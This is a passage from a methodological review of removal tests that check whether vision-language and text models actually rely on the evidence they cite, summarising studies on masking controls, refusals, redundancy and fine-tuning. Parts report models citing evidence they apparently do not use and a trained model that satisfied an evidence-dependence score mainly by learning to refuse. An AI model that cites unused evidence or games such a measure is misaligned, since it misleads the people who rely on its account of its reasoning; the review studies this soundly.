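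Smoothing joins scattered pixels into larger areas, and removing these destroys more information. Song and colleagues show this with random masks on photos of birds. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the masks removed half of each photo as scattered pixels, but 28% when they removed half as a single rectangle. Scattered missing pixels are easy to infer because the pixels around them look much the same. A control for a cited box must therefore match its shape as well as its area, or the box may seem important merely because it is compact.

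*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes another score meant to stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. To test it, the paper degrades an explanation method step by step with random changes, so the correct order from best to worst is known in advance. The paper reports that its score recovers this order better than existing scores do on images, time series and text. But the random changes may also make the masks more scattered, so a score could get the order right partly by rewarding compact masks.

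A citation test can use the idea without this weakness. The experimenter covers known evidence with a box, then moves the box away in steps, keeping its size and shape the same. If the test works, the box's effect on the answer should shrink as it uncovers the evidence.

### Regenerating the input

Generative infill, or inpainting, avoids both the strange fill and the visible outline, but it can paint the evidence back in or add misleading content. It can also make the control too mild. The generator will probably fill a box of empty floor with more floor, which hardly changes the control picture, whereas filling the box over the baby replaces the baby with something else. An experimenter can reduce these problems by generating several fills and checking each one, but the person or program checking them may miss a cue that the model uses.

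A more elaborate approach regenerates the whole input with selected content left out. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) applies this to models that score how unusual each part of a surveillance video is. These models don't answer questions or cite evidence, but the study is useful for its controls. The method converts the video's numerical features into a graph that links people and objects to actions and outcomes. A generator then rebuilds the features from a noisy version of them, guided by the graph with some nodes removed.

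D'Amicantonio and Bondarev compare each result with features rebuilt from the complete graph, so any damage from rebuilding alone cancels out. Their main tests used videos of crimes and accidents and measured how well six detectors separated unusual moments from normal ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Rebuilding the features from the complete graph changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome lowered the scores by 4.2 to 6.8 points, while removing the same number of random nodes raised or lowered them by at most 1.5 points.

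They also measured how far each edit moved the features. In the typical video, removing random nodes moved the features further than removing the outcome chains did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. In the videos with unusual events, the two edits moved the features about equally far.

However, the selective effect depends on how the graph encoder was trained. Training pushed it to react strongly when outcome chains were removed from videos with unusual events. Without that training, removing the chains had about the same effect as removing random nodes. The chains also depend on which vision-language model supplied the training graphs, and different models produced few of the same links for the same video. The detectors therefore respond to something these edits remove, but it may not be exactly the event named in the graph.

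### What a matched control repairs

A matched control avoids most of this machinery because it uses the original model. It cancels side effects only if they are equally strong in both places. For log-likelihoods, we can treat the effects as roughly additive:

gap = effect of losing the evidence + (side effects at the evidence − side effects at the control)

Suppose masking the evidence with a black box lowers the answer's log-likelihood by 0.9, of which 0.5 comes from the strangeness of the box and 0.4 from losing the evidence. If a control box elsewhere in the image also lowers it by 0.5, subtracting the two drops gives the correct effect of 0.4. If the control box covers a bare wall and lowers it by only 0.1, the subtraction gives 0.8, twice the true effect.

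Even equal side effects don't cancel completely when you compare flip rates, because an answer can flip only once. Suppose the black box alone flips 60% of the answers, and losing the evidence would independently flip 50%. Masking the evidence then flips 80%, because half of the remaining 40% flip too. That is 20 points more than the box alone, although losing the evidence alone would have flipped 50%.

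A control that falls on empty background is too lenient, like the boxes on bare floor in the CLEVRER videos. The problem can be more extreme on brain scans because, as Sridhar and colleagues note, some already contain black patches. A black control box placed on one of these patches changes nothing, so it can't cancel any side effects.

A control that overlaps the evidence is too strict, because it removes part of what it is supposed to leave in place. If the evidence fills seconds 3 to 7 of a ten-second recording, every control of the same length will overlap it. The experimenter can leave such recordings out, but the remaining ones will have shorter evidence or evidence nearer the ends, so the result may not apply to the recordings left out.

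### Matching on object, salience and position

A control matched on object masks another object of similar size that the model didn't cite. This prevents a citation from looking good just because it marks an object rather than the floor. But the other object may also matter to the answer. In the clip of the baby and the dog, masking the dog would be a poor control for a question about what the baby does as the dog walks away. An object that the question doesn't mention is safer, but it may be less important to the scene, which would make the test easier to pass.

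The experimenter can match salience, or how much a region stands out, by choosing a control region with similar contrast or a similar number of edges. Hooker and colleagues used an edge filter as one of their controls, to see whether attribution methods did better than picking out edges. Contrast and edge counts are safer than a measure taken from the tested model's own computation, because if we choose a control region that influences the model as much as the cited one does, the gap between their effects will be close to zero by design.

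People tend to put the main subject near the middle of a photo, so masking a corner as the control may be a milder edit because of its position alone. Mirroring the cited box left to right gives a control at the same height and the same distance from the centre. This fails when the box is already in the middle, because its mirror image covers the same evidence. In a document, if the cited sentence opens a paragraph, the equivalent control is the opening sentence of another paragraph.

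When a picture has several questions, the experimenter can use the box the model cited for a different question as a control. Such a box usually covers an object, stands out and has a typical position. The experimenter still has to check whether it overlaps the box cited for the question being tested or is relevant to that question, and may have to resize it.

Stricter matching leaves fewer suitable controls, and those that remain are more likely to contain evidence themselves. Reporting the gap for two or three kinds of control is therefore better than looking for a perfect one.

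Some side effects of masking occur only when the mask covers the evidence. A black patch looks like an unlit lamp when it covers the green lamp of a traffic light, but not when it covers the sky or a parked car. Masking another part of the picture as a control would not cancel this effect, but repeating the test with a different fill can reveal it.

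## How to measure the change in an answer

The third premise of a removal test is that the answer, or the model's confidence in it, changes more than it would by chance. Suppose a model is given a clip and answers that the animal at the door is a dog. We black out the frames it cites, and its answer changes to "cat". It may have guessed because the evidence was gone. But it may also answer "cat" one time in four on the unedited clip, or change its answer after any small edit. If it instead answers "I can't see the door", we have to decide whether that counts as a changed answer.

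### Running the same input twice

The simplest check is to run the unedited input again and see how often the answer changes anyway. For example, in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that control a simulated car use the camera image at all. They had reason to doubt it because, in their simulator, a policy of always slowing down travelled farther than a scripted controller that knew where the other cars were. The policy also crashed in only 3% of episodes, compared with 38% for the controller.

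Five models hosted by outside providers each received 144 frames and had to choose between stopping, slowing down, going straight, and moving left or right. Each model received every frame twice, along with altered versions that included a plain grey picture as a blind test.

Kimi K3 chose a different action on 77% of the frames when it was given the grey picture, and on 79% when it received the identical frame a second time. Subtracting the repeat rate from the grey-picture rate leaves −2 points, so the 77% doesn't show that the model's actions depended on the image. The repeat rate was close to the 80% expected from two random picks among five actions, even though the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was zero. By comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed 60% of its actions with the grey picture and only 2% on a repeat.

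The subtraction doesn't establish that Kimi K3 is random with respect to the image, although de Curtò and colleagues classify it that way. A controller might pick one of the five actions at random when it sees a road and always slow down when it sees grey. Two runs on the same road image would then disagree 80% of the time, and so would a run on the road and a run on grey. The subtraction would give zero, even though the controller behaves differently when the picture changes. Kimi K3 may be a milder case of this, because its mix of actions did differ between the image conditions. To find out, an experimenter would have to run each frame many times in each condition and compare how often each action comes up.

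The randomness may also depend on how the provider runs the model. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, Kimi K3 ran out of space on 60% of calls. With a higher limit and a fixed output format, it answered almost every time, but its answers were inconsistent. The same test half an hour earlier had given a repeat rate of 72% and a difference of +16 points. An experimenter therefore has to measure the repeat rate with the same settings as the removal test, and preferably in the same session.

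Repeat runs matter even more for flip rates, because a flip rate counts only answers that were correct at first. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and gets 120 right on the first run. On a second run with nothing edited, about 48 of those become wrong and about 48 of the other 80 become right. Its accuracy stays at about 60%, but its flip rate is about 40%.

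Ordinary variation between runs affects both the evidence edit and its matched control, so on average it cancels out of the difference between their flip rates. The flip rate for a plain repeat, with no edit, still helps interpret the control. If the control flips 21% of the answers and a plain repeat flips 20%, the control edit hardly disturbs the model. If the repeat flips only 2%, most of the 21% comes from the control edit.

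### Comparing with a harmless edit

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input may still change its answer after a trivial edit, and repeat runs don't detect this. For text, *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of the edit of interest with the effect of a paraphrase that should preserve the meaning. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the gender result isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

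They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with three yes/no questions about care, such as whether the patient can manage at home. The original study had concluded that changes in gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated four of its edits on two models: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colourful language. They used five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

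In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase.

The paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as much text as the edit does. On the question about managing at home, a paraphrase that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and one that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a short edit with a paraphrase that changes much more text would therefore make the edit's effect look too small.

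The method can detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. But the other 115 tests don't rule out an effect of gender or style, because the sample was small, the threshold for significance was strict, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline.

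In a removal test, the matched control already serves as a harmless edit. Paraphrasing the cited passage provides a different check because it changes the passage's wording but keeps its information. If deleting a contract clause flips 20% of the answers and rewording it flips 18%, the model may be reacting to the clause's exact wording rather than its meaning.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

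An edit can also change whether the model answers at all. When de Curtò and colleagues showed one model grey pictures, 54 of its 144 replies contained no readable action, compared with 1 of 144 for the real frames. Among the replies that did contain an action, the choice of action didn't differ, so the model's apparent strong response to the grey pictures came from the replies without one.

Some unreadable replies are refusals, and others come from models that ran out of tokens while reasoning, before they reached an answer. A refusal after masking may be what we want from a model that depends on its evidence. Running out of tokens is a technical failure, but it could become more common after an edit if the model reasons for longer about a confusing picture.

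How we count refusals can change the result a great deal. In this invented example, a model answered 100 questions correctly before the edits.

| | Still correct | Different answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence masked | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Control masked | 92 | 6 | 2 |

If we count refusals as wrong, the flip rates are 30% and 8%, a gap of 22 points. If we leave refusals out, the rates are 12.5% (10 out of 80) and about 6% (6 out of 98), a gap of about 6 points. The second gap is misleading because the questions we leave out are probably those where the model needed the evidence most, and because the two rates no longer cover the same questions. Reporting all three counts is best, as with the "unknown" answers that some models gave under heavy noise.

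Another option is forced-choice decoding, which lets the model pick only tokens that form a valid answer, such as "yes" or "no". This shows which answer the model gives when it can't refuse. But if each question has two options and the model guesses whenever it would have refused, about half of the refusals in the example turn into correct answers. The flip rates become 20% and 7%, a gap of 13 points. Forced choice therefore works best alongside a test that allows refusals.

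### Flips, margins and fixed answers

An experimenter with access to the model's token probabilities can also measure changes in probability that don't alter the written answer. One measure is the margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of another. A second is the log-likelihood of one fixed answer.

The table shows how the three measures respond to invented changes in the same question. The model's original answer is "yes".

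| | Yes | No | Refusal | Answer flips? | Fall in margin | Fall in log-likelihood of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Less sure | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | no | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Now favours "no" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | yes | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| Mostly refuses | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.82 | refusal | 0 | 1.61 |

Counting flips is easy to understand, works with any model, and measures changes a user would notice. It misses every loss of confidence that leaves the answer unchanged, as in the second row. It also exaggerates small changes near the boundary, because a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01.

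The margin shows a shift between two answers even when neither the answer nor the accuracy changes. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But swapping a biography to female lowered the margin in favour of "professor" by about 0.5, and the opposite swap raised it. The margins varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The margin therefore revealed a consistent bias that was barely visible in the number of changed answers, although a bias this small would change few decisions in practice.

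The margin doesn't reflect anything that affects both answers equally. In the last row of the table, it doesn't change even though the model has almost stopped answering. The margin also requires a second answer to compare with. This is easy to choose for yes/no questions, but for a free description of what the baby does, the result could depend heavily on which wrong description the experimenter picks.

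The log-likelihood of a fixed answer doesn't require an alternative answer to compare against, so it suits longer answers. It detects the shift to refusals that the margin misses, but it doesn't show where the lost probability went. If the edit moves probability from "crawls to the dog" to "goes over to the dog", the likelihood of the first wording falls although the meaning hardly changes. The matched control removes this effect only if it causes an equal shift in wording.

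Many companies don't release their models' token probabilities. An experimenter can estimate the probability of each answer by running the same input many times and counting the answers, but this is imprecise. With 20 runs, the estimate for an answer that the model gives half the time has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### An audit that scores one fixed answer

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-answer scoring to test whether training a model for accuracy makes it depend more on its evidence. The models receive a video and a description, such as "another person is fixing a doorknob", and must predict when the event starts and ends. An answer counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated interval is at least half of the total time the two intervals cover together.

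The interval is both the answer and a kind of citation. Jin and colleagues edit the frames in the annotated interval rather than in the one the model gave, but they analyse only questions where the model's interval was correct, so the two mostly overlap. For each question, they compute the log-likelihood of the annotated interval three times: on the original video, with the event's frames black, and with the same number of frames black elsewhere. They call the last edit a placebo. They average each log-likelihood over the tokens of the answer, and then calculate:

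evidence drop = log-likelihood on the original − log-likelihood with the event masked

placebo drop = log-likelihood on the original − log-likelihood with other frames masked

ψ = evidence drop − placebo drop

Γ = ψ after training − ψ before training

ψ is the gap for one model, and Γ is how much training changed it, averaged over the questions that the model got right both before and after. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an evidence drop of 0.12 and a placebo drop of −0.07, so its ψ was 0.19. The negative placebo drop means that hiding other frames made the correct interval slightly more likely. After fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated examples, the drops were 0.10 and 0.00. ψ was then 0.10, and Γ was −0.09.

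ψ is an average per token, and the answers have about 18 tokens, so a ψ of 0.19 comes to about 3.4 over the whole answer. Masking the event therefore made the correct interval roughly 30 times less likely than masking other frames did. The untrained model's written answers also already depended on the event. It found 54% of the events when other frames were masked, but only 17% when the event itself was masked.

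### How large a change counts

Training is partly random, so two copies of a model trained on the same data by the same method can still differ. To see how much this matters, Jin and colleagues trained two pairs of models. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random choices. They then treated one model in each pair as if it were the untrained version of the other, so any Γ between them could only come from chance.

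The two values of Γ were +0.06 and −0.15. Both had 95% intervals that excluded zero, so a bootstrap over the videos would have wrongly suggested a real difference. A bootstrap doesn't show how much a result would vary with another training run. The intervals reached at most 0.23 from zero. Jin and colleagues call this distance the audit's resolution and count Γ as an effect only if it is farther from zero than that. The resolution was 0.31 when they replaced the frames with ones from another video instead of black frames.

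The table shows the results for six versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained for accuracy. The untrained model found 48.0% of the events.

| Training | Accuracy gain (points) | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on annotated intervals | 9.4 | −0.09 |
| Preferring clean to corrupted video | 8.8 | −0.03 |
| Reward for overlap, trained by Jin and colleagues | 13.6 | 0.00 |
| Time-R1 (public model, reward for overlap) | 12.2 | +0.02 |
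| TimeZero (public model, reward for overlap) | 19.8 | −0.08 |
| VideoChat-R1 (public model, reward for overlap) | 20.1 | +0.05 |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but no Γ came near the resolution of 0.23. That resolution is about as large as the untrained model's whole ψ, so evidence dependence could have doubled without counting as an effect. All six estimates are far smaller than that, which makes a doubling unlikely but doesn't rule out small increases. Jin and colleagues also repeated the reward training twice with more frames per video and tested it on 600 other questions. Accuracy rose by about 16 points both times, while Γ was +0.04 and −0.07.

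Some of the new accuracy had little to do with the videos. With every frame black, the untrained model gave an interval for 12% of the questions, and the fine-tuned model did so for 78%. Always answering "the first ten seconds" would have been right 32% of the time. But the three public models got better at finding events, although they were no more dependent on seeing them than the untrained model was. When the event's frames were moved to another part of the video, their answers moved with them 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the untrained model's did.

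### Training on the gap

Because the model's own probabilities determine the evidence drop, a developer can train the model to increase it. Jin and colleagues first rewarded the evidence drop alone, while still training the model on correct intervals. The evidence drop rose to 2.44, but the placebo drop also rose, to 1.65. The model had learned to lose confidence whenever any part of the video was edited, a problem that measuring only the evidence drop would have missed.

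They corrected this with two more terms. To write them down, let r be the log-likelihood of the correct interval under the model in training minus its log-likelihood under the untrained model. The loss, which training tries to make small, then includes:

evidence margin = log(1 + exp(−β × [r(original) − r(event masked)]))

placebo contrast = log(1 + exp(−β × [r(others masked) − r(event masked)]))

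placebo bound = max(0, placebo drop − 1.25 × untrained placebo drop − 0.10)

β sets the scale of the first two terms. The evidence margin shrinks as the drop from masking the event grows. The placebo contrast shrinks only if that drop exceeds the drop from masking other frames (the placebo drop), so a model that reacts equally to both does not reduce this term. The bound adds a penalty once the placebo drop rises clearly above its original level. Training applied these terms to five kinds of edit, including black frames and frames from other videos.

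| Training objective | Evidence drop | Placebo drop | Γ | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence margin only | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.54 | +6.7 |
| With placebo contrast | 2.80 | 0.49 | +2.05 | −3.8 |
| With contrast and bound | 1.82 | 0.01 | +1.63 | +4.4 |

The middle row has the highest Γ, but its placebo drop is far above the untrained model's. Γ alone therefore isn't enough to judge a model, and the placebo drop should appear next to it.

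The full objective raised Γ in all five starting models, but often with drawbacks for accuracy. It improved accuracy less than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and it made VideoChat-R1 2.7 points less accurate. Adding the objective to the reward training with a small weight largely removed these drawbacks, raising accuracy by 15 to 16 points and Γ by about 0.9.

### Checking the result with forced intervals

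A model trained to score well on a measure may have learned only to satisfy that measure, so the result needs to be checked against the answers the model writes. Masking the event lowered the accuracy of the model in the last row from 52% to 9%. With other frames masked, its accuracy was 56%.

Many of the lost answers were refusals. The scored text consists of an opening tag, the two times and a closing tag. Almost all of this model's Γ, which measures the fall in likelihood, came from the tags and from the first token after the opening tag, where the model commits to giving a time or declining. The times contributed only 0.07, so the training had mostly taught the model to stop answering when it couldn't see the event.

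Jin and colleagues therefore forced the models to give an interval. They then compared how much more accuracy fell when the event was masked than when other frames were. This gap was 15 points larger for the trained model than for the untrained one, and 5 points larger for the model with ordinary fine-tuning. So the trained model's dependence on the event wasn't only a habit of refusing. The 5 points may partly reflect that the fine-tuned model was more accurate to begin with and so had more correct answers to lose.

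They also asked about a second event in the same video while still scoring the interval of the first. If the model had only learned to react to edits at the times named in the scored answer, changing the question would have made no difference. But in ten of eleven models trained this way from three of the starting models, masking the second event now did more damage than masking the first, relative to the untrained versions. In models based on VideoChat-R1, the effect only shrank, so those models were still partly reacting to where the edit was.

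### What fixed-answer scoring leaves out

The audit scores a fixed answer by placing its text directly after the question, but TimeZero and Time-R1 normally write out their reasoning first. Skipping the reasoning tests the models in a situation they rarely face in use. If a model finds the event while reasoning and then copies the time into its answer, scoring the answer without the reasoning may miss its dependence on the evidence.

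Putting the original reasoning back before the answer can hide the answer's dependence on the frames. Suppose the model wrote "the man kneels at the door at 14 seconds" when it saw the full video. If we mask the event but leave that sentence in place, the model can take the time from the sentence. If we instead let the model write new reasoning after each edit, both the reasoning and the answer can vary between runs, so we need repeat runs again.

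Jin and colleagues partly address this by also letting TimeZero and Time-R1 reason in full after each edit. They measured what share of the accuracy under the placebo mask was lost when the event was masked instead. The untrained model's share was 69%. TimeZero's was 1.3 points higher and Time-R1's was 4.4 points lower, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This supports the finding that training didn't make these two models depend more on the event, although the intervals include changes of several points.

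## Why an answer can survive the removal of its cited evidence

When an answer stays the same after a removal test, it is tempting to conclude that the model ignored the evidence it cited. Take the model that names a street correctly and cites the sign in two of the twenty frames where it is legible. We black out the sign in those two, and the model gives the same name. There are four possible reasons:

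1. The model never used the sign. It recognized the street from a clock tower and cited the sign because a sign looks like good evidence.
2. The same information is elsewhere in the input. The model can still read the sign in the other eighteen frames.
3. The model knew or guessed the answer without the video. The question may have mentioned a famous shop on that street.
4. The edit removed too little. The black boxes may have left the last few letters uncovered, or an outline may have given the answer away, as it probably did for models that still affirmed an object after a mask had covered it.

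The second reason is redundant evidence, meaning that more than one part of the input contains enough information to answer. The answer then depends on the name being visible somewhere, but not on the two frames the model cited. With the fourth reason, the test cannot show whether the answer depends on the cited evidence, because the information was never removed.

Further edits can help tell the reasons apart. The table shows what we would expect if each reason applied alone. In the fourth row, we assume that the sign appears only in the two cited frames.

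| Why the answer survived | Black out the whole video | Black out the sign in every frame | Use larger boxes in the two cited frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign never used | changes | stays | stays |
| Sign legible in other frames | changes | changes | stays |
| Answer known or guessed | stays | stays | stays |
| Boxes too small | changes | stays | changes |

In practice, these reasons combine. If the sign is readable in other frames and the model has also learned the shop's location in training, blacking out every sign still won't change its answer.

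### Two independent witnesses

Suppose a model reads a case file and estimates the probability that a suspect was at the station. Two witnesses who have never met each state that they saw him there. These are invented figures:

| Statements left in the file | Probability that he was there |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Either one alone | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either statement alone lowers the probability by 0.02, so an experimenter who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters much. Removing both lowers it by 0.85. Neither statement is necessary on its own, as with the email and the calendar entry that gave the same meeting date.

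One way to divide the 0.85 between the two statements is to remove them in both possible orders and average the results. Whichever statement is removed first accounts for 0.02 and the other accounts for 0.83, so each statement's average is 0.425. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

The figures still don't show how the model used the statements. It may have combined them, or relied on the first and used the second only when the first was missing. If both processes give the same probabilities in every row, no removal test can distinguish them.

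A model's memory can also support its answer, and the experimenter can't remove that memory by changing the input. If the model remembers from a news report that the suspect was at the station, its answer may survive the removal of both witness statements even if it used them when they were present.

### Cited boxes in synthetic and real videos

The study by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy shows how hard it can be to choose between these reasons. They trained models based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B to write grounded chains. They could produce exact training chains for CLEVRER's computer-generated videos, because each question comes with a program that computes the answer from a record of the scene. NExT-QA's real videos have no such record, so a larger model wrote their chains after seeing the correct answer, and an object detector drew the boxes.

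The test blacked out the boxes that a model had cited in its own chain. The control blacked out boxes of the same size at random positions on the same frames. The model wrote a new chain each time, but only the answer was scored. A later version of the test, on NExT-QA, blacked out the named people and objects (entities) in every frame. The table shows the share of correct answers that flipped, with gaps calculated from unrounded rates.

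| What the evidence edit masked | Evidence edit | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes (five models) | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 points |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes (five models) | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 points |
| NExT-QA, named entities in every frame (two models) | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 points |

One model trained on both kinds of chain had a gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 points on NExT-QA, so the contrast between the first two rows isn't just a difference between models.

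A grounding check would not have revealed this. On NExT-QA, 60–62% of the cited boxes matched the detector's box for the named entity, compared with 17–19% of random boxes of the same size. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered. For the models trained on CLEVRER chains, 76–78% of the boxes on CLEVRER matched the named object.

Many of the NExT-QA boxes were misplaced. One author checked 301 steps by hand and found the box on the entity in only 52% of them. But bad boxes don't explain the small gap, because it was still small on items where every box matched the detector's, ranging from −0.1 to 1.1 points across the five models.

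The random boxes covered 38–40% of the cited area on average, which may have made the control too strict. On items where the boxes didn't overlap the cited area, the gap was still only 0 to 0.6 points, and every interval included zero.

Another possible problem is that four of every five NExT-QA items ask about a wrong option. The correct answer to those items is "no", and masking a box rarely changes a "no" answer. On items about the correct option, masking the cited boxes flipped 3.6% of the answers and the control flipped 2.9%, so the gap was slightly larger but still small.

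### Removing the entity from every frame

The entities that the models named were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, while a citation covered only two. Redundant evidence could therefore explain why answers survived the masking of cited boxes. To test this, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used the detector to find each named entity in all 16 frames, then blacked out every detection along with the cited boxes. As a control, they placed boxes of the same sizes that didn't cover the entity.

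This produced the 4.7-point gap in the table. On items about the correct option, the edit flipped 18.0% of the answers, while the control flipped 7.6%. The edit also changed the model's choice among the five options for about 35% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 19–22% under the control.

So the answers depended on the named entities more than the first test suggested. But a completely black video flipped 27% of these two models' correct answers, about six times the 4.7-point gap. The models must have used much else in the videos, such as the setting and other people. The black boxes may also have left some evidence in place, such as the path of a moving person.

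### Did the models use the cited boxes at all?

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy give two possible explanations for the 0.3-point gap. The models may not use the cited box to answer, or they may use it but get the same content from elsewhere when it is blacked out. The test on every frame doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that had always relied on the other frames would give the same result.

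When the original box was blacked out, the models cited it again in only 14–17% of steps in their new chains and cited a different place on the same frame in 67–74%. When the mask was at a random position instead, they cited the original box again in 52–55% of steps.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy think this fits the second reading, in which the model finds the content elsewhere, but the evidence for that is weak. A model that found the baby in another frame should cite that frame, but the new box was usually on the same frame, where the baby was hidden. The data do show that the position of the box depends on the pixels there. The model may use those pixels to draw the box without using them for its answer.

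The citations were also unstable. With a random mask, 96–98% of the answers stayed the same, yet nearly half of the steps no longer cited the same box. An answer probably doesn't depend on one particular box if the model so readily draws another.

If the uncovered frames were making up for the covered ones, we might expect a larger gap where the citations covered more of the frames showing the entity. Four of the five models showed no such trend. This isn't strong evidence against redundancy, because the highest-coverage group started at 30%, which can leave the entity visible in most of its frames.

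The training data offers another explanation. In a sample of 100 NExT-QA training chains, 92 only located and described entities, with steps such as "Where is the white dog?". The data also paired the same steps with both a correct option and a wrong one. A model could therefore learn to write good citations without learning to base its answer on them. The two benchmarks differ in how redundant the evidence is, how the chains cite it and what the chains contain, so the results don't establish how much each difference matters. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest separating these effects by training on CLEVRER with NExT-QA-style chains, and on NExT-QA with citations that follow an entity through the video.

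### Controls with other objects and other models

One model's gap on CLEVRER disappeared when the control box covered another object instead of the floor, but the gap remained at 3.4 to 8.3 points for the four models trained on CLEVRER chains. In the NExT-QA test on every frame, the gaps were 3.7 and 4.4 points where at least half of the control boxes covered another entity. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy got these figures by sorting their existing random controls. Such controls cover other objects more often in crowded videos, so the figures may not apply to emptier ones.

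They also tested models that write no chains. When they masked the evidence another model had cited on NExT-QA, one of these models flipped 1.4% of its correct answers, compared with 1.6% under the control, so the masks themselves weren't creating a gap. Answers can depend on the right evidence whether or not the model writes a chain. On CLEVRER, masking the annotated evidence gave gaps of 6.3 to 11.9 points for models without chains and 6.2 to 9.4 points for models with them.

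The test was not run on every frame with a model that writes no chains. The other main limits are the small models, the single benchmark of real videos for the main result, and the absence of any publicly released model built to cite video evidence. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs, and only one of the NExT-QA training recipes had a second run.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

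With text, an experimenter can delete a whole passage without leaving an outline, but the model may still answer from redundant evidence or memory. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, tested models on questions that require information from more than one document, with five retrieved passages for each question. For each question, they chose one passage, preferably one that the model reported using and that annotators had marked as support. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy. The table shows the share of correct answers.

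| Model and benchmark | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

Replacing the cited evidence did about as much damage as removing it. Replacement kept the number of passages the same, so the shorter input probably didn't cause the damage from removal. Jain and Vedam didn't run the matched control, which would have been to remove an uncited passage.

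Many answers were still correct after the removal. Memory may explain some of them, since Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no passages. But the prompt for that test told the model to use its own knowledge, while the other prompts told it to use only the passages provided. The 22% therefore estimates how many questions the model could answer from memory, which may be more than it did answer that way in the removal test.

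### When two passages support the answer

Jain and Vedam also took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages, and removed two of those passages, separately and together. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Average F1 fell by 0.205 without the first passage, by 0.186 without the second, and by 0.493 without both.

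Most of the difference arises because different questions depend on different passages, not because the passages are redundant, as in the case of the two witnesses. If one question depends entirely on its first passage and another depends entirely on its second, removing either the first passages or the second passages breaks one answer. Removing both breaks both answers, which doubles the average damage even though neither question has redundant evidence.

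To rule this out, we have to compare the removals within each question. On average, removing both passages lowered F1 by only 0.046 more than removing whichever single passage lowered it more. So for most questions, removing one passage would have revealed the dependence, provided it was the right one.

In 7 of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these questions asked the model to identify a book series, and the passages were an article on the series and another on one of its books. The model named the right series when it had either article, but a different one when it had neither. Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary, but the passages act as substitutes because the model needs only one of them.

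### Removing citations round after round

Another way to deal with redundant evidence is to use the model's own citations to find and remove it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, decides whether they support or refute the claim, and cites the sentences it relied on. The experimenter deletes those sentences and asks again, then deletes whatever the model cites next, for four rounds in all. The model can also answer that there isn't enough information, which it should ideally do once the evidence is gone.

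For each round r, they compute the share of the original accuracy that remains:

gᵣ = accuracy after round r / accuracy before any removal

The table shows this share for two of the four datasets, FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and SciFact (scientific claims to check against abstracts). The last row gives results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned in the usual way, on claims with their evidence.

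| Model | FEVER, 1 round | FEVER, 4 rounds | SciFact, 1 round | SciFact, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 89% | 89% | 90% | 85% |

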